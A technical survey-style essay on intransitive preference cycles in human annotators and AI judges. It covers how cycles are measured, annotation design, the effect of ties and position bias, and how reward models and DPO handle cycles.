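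If someone flips a fair coin for each of 20 choices and takes a random time over each one, there is a 35% chance that her raw, unsmoothed counts will show one option chosen at least as often as the other at every time limit. When this happens on all three pairs of a triple, the three apparent preferences form a cycle a quarter of the time. The participants were clearly not flipping coins on every pair, but one false preference can be enough to turn a transitive order into a cycle.

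One of the paper's examples is a participant in the second experiment whose choices formed a cycle with proportions of 65%, 90% and 60%. All three links passed the test, so the paper counts the cycle as a genuine violation. But 60% is 12 choices out of 20, and someone choosing at random between two options would pick the same one at least that often about a quarter of the time.

Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, reanalysed data from the same 30 people without using response times. The original study had classified 18 of them as intransitive. Brown and colleagues assigned seven to models that allow intransitivity and 14 to transitive models, and left nine undecided. If the two papers number the participants in the same way, the person with the 65%, 90% and 60% is among the 14 assigned to transitive models.

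The method also requires fast choices to reflect strong preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that inattention usually slows people down, and they found no significant difference in violation rates between the first and second halves of sessions. But in the experiment by Birnbaum and colleagues, some people may have clicked before they finished reading. In an easier layout of the choice between A and C, where their model attributes every wrong answer to error, the median wrong answer in the first round took 7.2 seconds and the median right answer took 11.0. This is weak evidence, because there were only about seven wrong answers.

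Practice also makes response times a less reliable measure of preference strength. In the same experiment, median times fell from around ten seconds in the first round to less than four in most of the last, while many people changed their preferences. Someone who slowly chose C at first and quickly chose A later would appear to have a stronger pull towards A, even if she was faster only because of practice.

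I think these experiments show that some people repeat the same preference cycles, because students in Tversky's study followed a predicted pattern for five weeks and one of them described the rule behind it. How common this is remains unclear, since estimates range from almost nobody to about a third of participants, depending on the gambles and the analysis.

### What carries over to annotation

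These percentages can't be used as estimates for AI responses. The experimenters often chose gambles that were likely to produce cycles, and the participants made each choice many times. Annotators usually see a pair once, and different people may judge the three pairs in a triple.

The cycles probably arise when people compare options one feature at a time, which can make their preferences intransitive. If people instead form an overall impression of each option and compare the impressions, their preferences are transitive. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments, one of them a preregistered replication, in which people violated transitivity much less often when the display helped them combine the features of each option. An annotation interface that asks for separate comparisons of accuracy, tone and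 length might therefore produce more cycles than one that asks annotators to judge each response as a whole, though this has not been tested on text.

Responses also differ in which features they have. *Incomplete Information Consumer Choice* finds that shoppers give more weight to attributes listed for every product compared than to attributes listed for only some, and that this can make their preferences intransitive. Something similar could happen if A and B both cite sources, B and C both include worked examples, and C and A both give a short summary. The annotator would then compare each pair on a different basis.

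### A minimum design for text

To find out whether cycles in annotations are slips, a developer needs data that ordinary preference datasets lack:

| What to collect | Why |
|---|---|
| All three pairs of a triple from the same annotator, with an identifier | To separate one person's cycle from a majority cycle |
| Each pair at least twice in a session, with left and right swapped | To measure the error rate and detect a habit of choosing one side |
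| A second session, at least a week later | To see whether the cycle persists |
| The time taken for each choice | To find answers given without reading and, with many repeats, to apply the response-time test |

The smallest version needs six judgments per annotator for each triple, or 12 with the second session. Suppose 200 annotators judge one triple, 10 of them have a genuine cycle, and everyone errs 10% of the time. If each annotator judges each pair once, we expect about seven cycles from the 10 annotators with a genuine cycle and about 17 from the other 190. If each judges every pair twice and we count only those who give the same cycle both times, we expect about five from the 10 and one from the 190. The true-and-error model also uses the remaining answers and does not require equal error rates.

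Repeating the comparisons also distinguishes a cycle from indifference. An annotator who sees no difference between A, B and C but must choose will contradict herself on about half of the repeated pairs, which supports recording a tie. If she gives the same three answers again, she probably has a reason for each, and a tie would misrepresent her preferences.

The main difficulty is that an annotator may well recognise a paragraph and repeat her earlier answer, which would make slips look like settled preferences. Tversky's students, by contrast, were not sure whether they had seen the same pair twice. Other prompts should therefore come between the repeats. Birnbaum and colleagues slightly changed the amounts in the second version of their gambles, and a developer could similarly make small changes to the wording of the responses, though this might change their quality.

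Timing is also harder to use with text, because annotators spend most of the time reading. Both answers to a pair involve the same text, so length alone does not bias the comparison between them, but familiarity does if the annotator reads faster the second time. A better measure would start the clock once she indicates that she has finished reading. The full response-time test would still need many repeats. At 20 per pair, she would make 60 judgments about the same three responses.

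A cheaper option is to pool response times across people. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses response times in surveys to infer a group's preferences. For annotation, this would require equally strong preferences to produce equal response times in everyone, which is doubtful when annotators read at different speeds. Pooled times could supplement repeated judgments but could not identify which annotators have a cycle.

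## How often cycles appear in human annotations and AI judgments

Many preference datasets cannot be used to measure how often annotators produce cycles. A cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt and a judgment on each pair that forms the cycle, so a dataset with only one pair per prompt contains no cycles, no matter how inconsistent its annotators are.

Preferences derived from comparing scores cannot form a cycle, even when a prompt has several responses. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. Nearly all come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has the higher score. Scores therefore fall at every step along a chain of these preferences, so the chain can never return to its start.

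Where cycles can occur, the rate to expect depends on the number of responses. A set of n responses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and only n! of the possible patterns of verdicts are rankings. If someone tosses a coin for each pair, the chance of at least one cycle is therefore

1 − n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2).

This is 25% for three responses, 62.5% for four, 88% for five and 99.8% for seven.

### Human annotators

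*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports how often cycles appear in Summarize from Feedback, a dataset in which people compared summaries two at a time. Among randomly drawn sets of five summaries of the same text, 1.6% contained at least one cycle.

That is far below 88%, but most of the sets were incomplete, and a cycle can't be detected if one of its comparisons is missing. The dataset has an average of 6.3 comparisons per text, while even five summaries form ten pairs.

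In the same paper, Liu, Guo and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels at random, and the share of sets with a cycle rose to 12.4%. If the sets had been complete and correctly ranked, the same change would have produced cycles in 45% of them. The sparse data therefore contain perhaps a quarter of the cycles that complete comparisons would. If that also holds for the original labels, the human rate for complete sets of five would be around 6%.

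The count does not distinguish a cycle in one annotator's choices from a cycle that several annotators produced together. For comparison, no individual designer's choices in *TASTE* contained a cycle. Two datasets are weak evidence for any general claim about people, and neither involves long chatbot answers.

### AI judges

Researchers can ask an AI judge about every pair, so the data on AI judges are more complete. But the published rates range from under 1% to 68%, mainly because they measure different things. The 68% figure comes from Yu and colleagues, who count responses instead of sets. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) also counts patterns that involve ties.

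| Source | What the rate counts | Rate | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | Sets of three answers that form a cycle | 4.7% (GPT-4o), 12.2% (Llama-4), 15.3% (Gemini-2.5) | 25% or 50% |
| *Voting with the Graph* | Sets of four responses with at least one cycle | 5.0% (GPT-5.2) to 8.2% (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 62.5% |
| Liu, Guo and colleagues | Sets of five summaries with at least one cycle | 3.8% (Phi-3-medium) to 17.5% (GPT-3.5) | 88% |
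| Xu and colleagues | Sets of three responses with any intransitive pattern, including ties | 4.0% to 8.5% (GPT-4-Turbo) | 52% if win, loss and tie are equally likely |
| Yu and colleagues | Responses in an intransitive component, with seven responses per question | 67.96% (Qwen2.5-Max) | 96% |

None of these judges is among the strongest models today, so the table is better evidence about the measures than about the judges developers now use.

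The first row has two chance levels because Jahan and colleagues do not state whether their rates include sets of three in which the verdicts on B already rule out a cycle. This happens when B beats both A and C, which they call "not testable", and also when B loses to both. If the rates leave out both kinds of set, coin tosses would give cycles in 50% of the remaining sets. The rates among all sets of three would then be only about 1.6% for GPT-4o and 5.7% for Gemini-2.5, assuming that each response is equally likely to be labelled B.

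The chance level for *Voting with the Graph* is also too high for a fair comparison. Its sets come from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that groups one good response with three worse ones. If the good response wins all its comparisons, only the other three can form a cycle, and the chance level drops to 25%.

### Counting responses instead of sets

Yu and colleagues build a graph for each question and find its strongly connected components, as in contraction. They divide the number of responses in intransitive components by the total number of responses. The 67.96% is an average over five sets of questions, whose individual percentages range from 64% to 75%.

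A few verdicts can push this measure very high. In the earlier example of nine responses, where the only error was that the worst beat the best, the same data give three very different figures:

- 1 of the 36 comparisons is wrong (2.8%).
- 7 of the 84 possible sets of three form a cycle (8.3%).
- All nine responses belong to one intransitive component (100%).

The 67.96% figure for Qwen2.5-Max means that contraction would put about two thirds of the responses into tied classes of three or more, not that two thirds of the model's verdicts were inconsistent. The figure is therefore useful for estimating how much contraction would erase from a ranking.

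### Ties

The measure also counts components that contain no cycle of strict preferences, because Yu and colleagues draw ties as two-way arrows. They count a component as intransitive if it has more than two responses and at least one untied pair. In the semiorder described earlier, where A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, all three responses therefore count as intransitive.

The rule is so sensitive that, in an extreme case, changing one judgment can move the measure from 0% to 100%. If a judge ties all 21 pairs of the seven responses to a question, the measure is 0%. If she ties 20 pairs and prefers one response in the last, it is 100%.

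Xu and colleagues show how much ties matter with the same set of verdicts. They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, and took the judge's average probability of preferring one response as its verdict. In their main analysis, a probability between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie. Three pairs can come out in 27 ways if ties are possible, and 14 of these are intransitive, but only two are preference cycles. Without the tie band, only those two remain:

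| Judge | With near-ties | Preference cycles only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% | 0.3% to 2.0% |

The ranges cover four sets of three models, and the sets differ in how close their models are in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo looks much less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo when near-ties are included, but the difference almost disappears when only preference cycles count. GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistency rates were highest when all three models were of similar quality, as the noise models in an earlier section predict.

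*Voting with the Graph* does the opposite and draws no arrow for a tie, so more ties mean fewer cycles. Of the four prompts it tested with Qwen3-32B as the judge, the one with the fewest cycles (2.3%) was also the least accurate (76.8%), and the one with the most cycles (6.7%) was the most accurate (85.7%). The paper attributes the lower cycle rates to cautious prompts, which lead the judge to declare more ties. When Yu and colleagues allowed their judge to declare ties, their measure for Qwen2.5-Max rose from 68% to 77%. This does not conflict with the other result, because a tie adds a link in their graph.

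### The order of presentation

AI judges often favour a response because it comes first or second in the prompt. This bias can create cycles or hide them, depending on how researchers present the pairs.

In the procedure that Liu, Guo and colleagues describe, the responses have a fixed order and the judge sees each pair once, with the earlier response first. A judge that always chose the first response would reproduce that order, a ranking with no cycles. Their results suggest that position bias can lower the cycle rate in this way. When they swapped the two summaries, Mistral-7B changed its verdict on 40% of pairs, but only 4.9% of its sets of five contained a cycle. GPT-3.5 changed its verdict less often, on about a third of pairs, but 17.5% of its sets contained a cycle.

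Asking about each pair in both orders removes this false consistency, but researchers must then decide how to handle verdicts that disagree. Yu and colleagues record a tie, which can add the responses to an intransitive component. Xu and colleagues average the two probabilities, which often gives a near-tie if the judge mostly follows position. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than 96% of instructions had at least one verdict that changed with the order. Its averaged probabilities peaked sharply at 50%, which is why its rate depends so heavily on the tie band.

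### Rankings that shift with the baseline

AlpacaEval normally ranks models by how often the judge prefers their responses to those of one fixed baseline model. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings, and on average two rankings agreed on the position of 61% of the models.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles between models once they averaged the verdicts over all instructions. A ranking can change with the baseline even without a cycle. For example, model A may narrowly beat B while B beats the baseline by more than A does, perhaps because B's strengths match the baseline's weaknesses. Departures from the Bradley–Terry model were often small. GPT-4-Turbo was even with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus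 68% of the time, and the observed rate was 72%.

A cycle between models appeared when the researchers used one judgment per pair, in a random order, instead of averaging four. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. This cycle is probably noise, because it was absent from the more careful measurement.

### Benchmark metrics as voters

Cycles can also occur when nobody makes a mistake. *Beyond Arrow*, which treats benchmark metrics as voters, gives this example from the formal logic questions of MMLU, a standard knowledge test:

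| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter outputs are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each metric ranks the three models consistently, so the cycle comes entirely from conflict between the metrics. An annotator who always chose the model that was better on two of the three metrics would produce the same cycle every time, as in the earlier example with three criteria.

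The paper's figure of 51 out of 57 MMLU subjects with a cycle, mentioned earlier, comes from a search, so it doesn't measure how often cycles occur. The paper measures that in a separate analysis. With three models and three metrics, 1.7% of cases form a cycle, compared with 5.6% for random rankings. With nine models, the figures are 20% and 86%. Many of the combinations include several versions of accuracy, which rarely rank models differently. When the three metrics are accuracy, time and length, 19% of cases contain a cycle across sets of three to nine models. Conflicting criteria therefore produce cycles regularly, though less often than random rankings would.

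### What a rate says about noise

*Voting with the Graph* assumes in its noise model that cycles come mainly from random errors by the judge, though it acknowledges that responses with different strengths can lead to genuine intransitivity. Its simulations do not test this assumption, because random error is their only source of cycles.

The simplest kind of noise, independent slips that are equally common on every pair, produces cycles in at most 25% of sets of three, as calculated earlier. None of the rates above exceeds that limit, so all of them could be due to noise. The cycles could also be genuine, since the metrics formed cycles in 1.7% of sets of three without any slips. That is a higher rate than GPT-4-Turbo's in three of its four tests.

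A low cycle rate does not show that a judge is accurate. With its most accurate prompt, Qwen3-32B chose the wrong response in 14.3% of the comparisons that had a known answer. If it made independent errors at that rate on every pair, about 34% of sets of four would contain a cycle, but only 6.7% did. An independent error rate of about 2.3% would produce that figure, so most of its errors must be of a kind that seldom creates cycles. They could come from a consistent bias, since a judge that always preferred the longer response would never produce a cycle. They could also come from confusing two responses that are next to each other in quality, because swapping neighbours in a ranking only gives a different ranking.

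The results in *LFQA-HP-1M* also show that judges can differ in consistency but have similar accuracy. GPT-4o, Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 all agreed with human preferences 68% or 69% of the time, although their cycle rates differed by a factor of three.

Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing tends to increase the number of cycles. When GPT-4-Turbo compared the three models of similar quality, its preference cycles rose from 23 to 47 of the 805 instructions, even though fewer of its verdicts depended on the order of presentation. Liu, Guo and colleagues found the same tendency in DeepSeek-V2, whose rate on summaries rose from 6.9% to 20.6%. They suggest that the judge may apply different standards to different pairs when it reasons. If so, its explanations might show which standard decided each comparison. But the reasoning could also vary for no good reason, and neither paper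 distinguishes between these two possibilities.

Swapping the order of the two responses gives better evidence of what causes cycles than the cycle rate does. When GPT-4-Turbo judged without reasoning, 22 of its 23 cycles included at least one verdict that changed with the order. Such verdicts were common overall, but cycles occurred in 3.7% of the instructions with at least one such verdict and in only 0.5% of those without any. Most of this judge's cycles therefore depend on at least one pair for which it had no stable preference. That supports recording a tie for the unstable pair, but contraction would also erase the judge's preferences on the other two pairs, which may be stable.

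## Studies of why annotators disagree and what a tie conceals

When annotators' choices form a cycle, the votes show which response won each comparison but not why. A tie can conceal how strongly people preferred each winner, which people preferred it, what criterion they used, and whether they had a view at all. Researchers have studied all of these, but mostly one pair of responses or one rating at a time.

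Disagreement among annotators and cycles can each occur without the other. Suppose 60 annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40 rank them C, B, A. They disagree about every pair, but the majorities form the order A, B, C. Now suppose all 100 apply the InstructGPT instructions from the earlier example, in which a large gain in helpfulness outweighs a slight loss of truthfulness but a small gain does not. They agree about every pair, and their shared judgments form a cycle. Studies of disagreement can therefore suggest what a tie might conceal, but not how often cycles have a given cause.

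### Causes of disagreement about a single pair

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of disagreement over AI responses. It uses MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five. It counts a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By that definition, annotators were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

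The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and listed the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The study concludes that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not annotators' mistakes. However, the causes were inferred from the text, without asking the annotators. When annotators disagreed about two responses of different lengths, for example, the reason may not have been length. The study also does not count cycles.

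### How strongly people preferred the winner

Suppose a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response A gives full instructions and warns against hot water, B leaves out the warning, and C says only to use salt and cold water. An annotator finds A much better than B, B slightly better than C, and C slightly better than A because C is quicker to read. Merging the three responses into a tie discards her strong preference for A over B along with the two slight ones.

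Strong preferences may also be more stable than weak ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 comparisons (74%) where they had first called it much better, but in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. The gap could be due to chance in a sample this small (p ≈ 0.17).

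Overall, participants chose the same side 68% of the time. If every change were a full reversal caused by independent slips, the error rate would be 20% per answer, and about 16% of triples would form cycles. The real figure is probably lower, because participants could also move to "about the same".

A tie also makes strong preferences that cancel out look like indifference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a reward model should give the two responses in a divided pair equal or nearly equal scores, which would improve on the models they tested. In one model trained on HelpSteer2, the score gap for deeply divided pairs was closer to the gap for agreed pairs than to the gap for ties. The average gap was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when each response had annotators who strongly preferred it, and 0.86 when most annotators called a tie.

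Equal scores still do not show whether annotators are divided or indifferent. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained models that give each response a distribution of rewards, with a mean and a variance. They count a difference in reward of less than 0.5 as a tie and a difference of at least 1.5 as a strong preference. Suppose the average difference between two responses is zero. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call a tie. If it is 2, the model predicts that only 20% will call a tie, while 23% will strongly prefer one response and 23% the other.

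The new model was somewhat better than the ordinary Bradley–Terry model at finding divided pairs. Given one strongly divided pair and one other pair from MultiPref, it would pick out the divided one 62% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model would do so 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

### Which people preferred it

Suppose, in another invented example, that a prompt asks how mortgage interest works. Response A uses an everyday analogy, B works through an example with figures, and C gives the formula. Newcomers rank them A, B, C, people about to buy a home rank them B, C, A, and accountants rank them C, A, B. If the three groups are equally large, their combined rankings form Condorcet's cycle. Contraction would record the three explanations as a tie, although every group has a clear favourite and a developer who knew a user's group could show that user the group's favourite.

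Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Their main example is a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to score such information lower, which helps the majority a little and harms the minority a lot. This example has no cycle, but a tie would serve the low-income students better than the majority verdict does, and giving the model the user's income would serve both groups better still.

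The choice of annotators can matter even when overall results look stable. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that small leaderboards of AI systems hide large disagreements between annotator pools on individual items.

Developers cannot recover the groups from votes alone if each annotator judges only one pair. Halpern and colleagues explain that a population in which everyone is indifferent then looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. They cite results showing that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the types of annotator, under certain conditions. By contrast, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, find that in their setting pairwise comparisons do not identify users' hidden preferences, even with infinitely many users, if each gives a finite number of answers.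 Rankings of three or more responses do identify them, but a ranking can never show that an annotator's own preferences are cyclic, which makes rankings a problem for anyone studying cycles.

### Which criterion they used

A third invented example is a prompt that asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets. Response A gives a detailed answer with doses, B gives a brief answer with a caution, and C only refers the user to a pharmacist. Raters judging helpfulness prefer A to B and B to C, while raters judging safety rank the responses in the opposite order. If the developer collects the first two comparisons under the helpfulness instructions and the comparison of C and A under the safety instructions, the combined data form a cycle, which disappears once the developer separates the data by criterion.

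This cycle requires either a third criterion or a mix of raters that varies between pairs. If 60% of raters judge helpfulness and 40% judge safety on every pair, the majorities follow the helpfulness order.

Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons has such a mix, with about half of the comparisons judged on each criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on it that predict a distribution of scores for each response, then measured the share of the variation in scores explained by the response itself. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. They did not count cycles, but their method detected the missing criterion without labels for it.

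The distributions also show what a developer loses by treating conflicting criteria as a tie. Suppose a refusal and a harmful but informative answer both have an average score of 0, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. A tie makes them equal, but a cautious developer could compare the scores at the 1st percentile of each distribution, which are −1.2 for the refusal and −4.7 for the harmful answer, and choose the refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this rule on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. One of the distributional models did so 32% of the time with average scores, but only 13% with the cautious rule.

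A missing criterion can look like noise. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model trained on the same Anthropic dataset contradicted the human label on 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of those it got wrong both times. They attribute part of the problem to noisy labels. But GPT-4 Turbo applied one fixed priority between helpfulness and harmlessness to every pair, while the raters had used different criteria for different parts of the data, so some of the apparent noise may come from this difference in criteria.

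Annotators can also weigh criteria differently under identical instructions. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared pieces of writing and agreed barely more often than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their overall choices correlated with different qualities, such as clarity for some and emotional immediacy for others. The paper calls these groupings of annotators exploratory. Annotators may also have chosen a favourite first and then rated its qualities to match.

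### Whether they had a view at all

In the last invented example, the prompt is just "Hi" and the responses are "Hello! How can I help?", "Hi there! What can I do for you?" and "Hey! What's on your mind?" The interface requires a choice, so an annotator with no preference clicks at random on all three pairs and may produce a cycle.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations are of this kind. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people rated content from 0 to 100. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for the same way of sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

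In one of the datasets, they found 44 cases in which the same person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them into four types. The last column below applies their advice to cycles, which they do not discuss.

| Type | Cases | Their advice | For a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | Exclude or give less weight | Delete |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | Improve the question | Ask again with a clearer criterion |
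| Faulty measurement, such as careless reading | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators | Ask again after fixing it |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Use for training | Keep the preferences |

The sample contains only inconsistent ratings, so the 25 cases do not show that 57% of all annotations reflect no opinion. The researchers also judged the type largely from the content. They acknowledge that choosing between two concrete responses is often easier than rating an abstract quality, and that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

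In the other dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing people at random would also reverse some close majorities, but would not explain the direction of the change. Annotators with below-average inconsistency gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the rest, so the inconsistent answers did not cancel out.

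This does not show that the verdicts the filter keeps are more accurate. An annotator who rates almost every prompt 100 is strict and perfectly consistent, so the filter would keep her even if she never read the prompts carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

### Ties, deletion or asking again

If Ghafouri and colleagues are right, cycles contain less information than defenders of genuine intransitivity suppose. But their argument supports deleting cycles better than turning them into ties. A tie with a target of one half trains the reward model to score the responses as equally good, but an annotator with no opinion has given no evidence about their quality. A tie also keeps inconsistent annotators in the data, and the 13-point shift shows that their answers can push the result in one direction.

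Deletion is risky too, because the developer can't tell from a single cycle which type it is. The only way to find out is to repeat the questions, as in the design described earlier. If the annotator's answers change at random, the developer can delete them, or record a tie if she says she sees no difference. Even an explicit tie should be interpreted carefully, because *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* finds that features of the question predict draws better than the closeness of the two models' ratings does.

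Asking annotators the same question again cannot detect every problem. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can repeat their own answers every time, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend separate checks on how people interpret the criteria. Repeating every comparison would be expensive, but a developer could start with the triples that form cycles and, as a baseline, a random sample of those that do not.

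### What tied rewards do to the trained model

Equal rewards leave the starting model's relative frequencies unchanged, as noted earlier. This is because standard training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues give the exact formula for the ideal result:

trained probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × e^(β r(y)),

where r(y) is the reward of response y, and a larger β means a weaker penalty.

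Suppose A, B and C have tied rewards and the starting model writes only these three, in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%. Every mix then earns the same average reward, so the best choice is to keep the starting proportions, which incurs no penalty. If the starting proportions were 5%, 15% and 80%, the same tie would leave C at 80%, so the outcome depends on the starting model's proportions, which no annotator chose.

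*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* derives the same result for DPO. For each pair, the ideal ratio of the two trained probabilities is the starting ratio multiplied by the odds that people prefer the first response, raised to the power β. A tie has odds of 1, so it leaves the starting ratio unchanged. A 70% preference has odds of 2.33, so with β = 10 it multiplies the starting ratio by about 4,800. DPO cannot fit a cycle any better than a reward model can, because the probability ratios of A to B, B to C and C to A must multiply to 1, while the odds in the running example multiply to 5.3.

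A weak penalty does not restore the rarer responses. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that when the penalty is weak, the standard objectives tend to concentrate on a single group of high-reward responses, even if other responses earn equal rewards. This is consistent with the formula, since equal rewards preserve any imbalance in the starting model and a weak penalty magnifies small differences in reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that each outcome's probability becomes proportional to its reward. Without a penalty, each response in a three-way tie would then have a probability of one third, which matches the tie but still ignores the annotators' preferences between the three.

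### Methods that preserve the shares of groups

If a cycle comes from groups with different tastes, a developer may want each group's favourite to appear in proportion to the group's size. The simplest way is to pick an annotator at random and use her first choice. In the running example, with D set aside, this method picks A 45% of the time, B 30% and C 25%.

That requires knowing people's first choices, which can't be worked out from pairwise percentages. Suppose instead that 35 of 100 people rank the responses A, B, C, 10 rank them B, A, C, 20 rank them B, C, A, and 35 rank them C, A, B. The majorities are again 70%, 65% and 55%, but A and C are now each the first choice of 35 people.

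In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose population-proportional alignment, which works within this limit. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers A to each alternative, so this group cannot be larger than A's lowest vote share against any alternative. This gives upper bounds of 45% for A, 30% for B and 35% for C. The method divides each bound by their sum, 110%, to get shares of 40.9%, 27.3% and 31.8%. Each response's share is then at least 1/1.10, or 91%, of the fraction of people whose favourite it is, whichever of the two populations is the true one.

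The table compares this with other approaches for the first population. The last column gives the lowest ratio of a response's output share to the share of people who rank it first. The scores in the second row are the Bradley–Terry scores fitted earlier.

| Method | A | B | C | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie, starting from 80, 15 and 5 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.20 |
| Fitted scores, same start, β = 10 | 97.8% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.01 |
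| Even mix | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.74 |
| Maximal lottery | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 0.42 |
| Population-proportional | 40.9% | 27.3% | 31.8% | 0.91 |

The tie does better here than the fitted scores, which turn A's small lead into near-total dominance. But the tie's ratio depends on the starting model and could be much lower.

Giving each group a proportional share means giving up some majority support. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee every group a share and also always choose a response that beats all the others. They tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The Borda winner beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons, but choosing it left some films' supporters with nothing. The proportional method won only 60% of comparisons but gave every film at least 49% of its supporters' share. Developers can adjust a setting in the method to get results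 between these two.

The results for language models were less clear. When users differed in the writing style they wanted, the proportional method raised the lowest ratio from 0.38 under DPO to 0.50, while the win rate against the starting model fell only from 85% to 84%. When users differed in expertise, the ratio rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences in both tests, so neither shows how the method works with human annotators.

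Other methods protect groups without representing them in proportion to their size. Chidambaram and colleagues sort annotators into hidden types, train a language model for each, and combine these into one model that minimizes the largest regret of any type. This can give a small group as much influence as a large one. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) presents a method for finding models that cannot be improved for one group without making another worse off. This guarantee is weaker, since a model that serves only one group perfectly may satisfy it.

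Proportional output suits differences in taste better than differences in accuracy. With D back in the running example, the population-proportional method gives it 15% of the output because 20% of annotators prefer it to everything else. That may be fair if they like D's style. But if D contains a factual error they missed, the method would repeat the error in about one answer in seven, whereas contraction would at least keep D below the other three.

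## Training experiments that merge, break or delete cycles

No published experiment appears to merge every cycle in a preference dataset into a tie and then train a reward model on those ties. The closest experiments tie some responses, remove a link from each cycle, or delete or relabel conflicting comparisons. They train judges, reward models or policies (the language models that write the responses). A method that works for one kind of model may not work for another, because a judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

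### Judges

To clean the training data for a judge, Yu and colleagues first find the strongly connected components, as contraction does. They then apply Copeland's rule within each component, so that only responses with equal numbers of wins tie, rather than the whole component. They keep the original verdicts that agree with the new ranking, about 80% of the data, and discard the rest.

When there are only three responses and they form a cycle, they all tie and the method discards all three verdicts, just as contracting the cycle and deleting the ties would. The method does much better than contraction in the earlier example of nine responses, where the worst beats the best. Responses 1 and 2 have seven wins each, responses 8 and 9 have one each, and the others fall in order between them. The method discards the wrong verdict and the two verdicts between tied responses, and keeps the other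 33, which are all correct.

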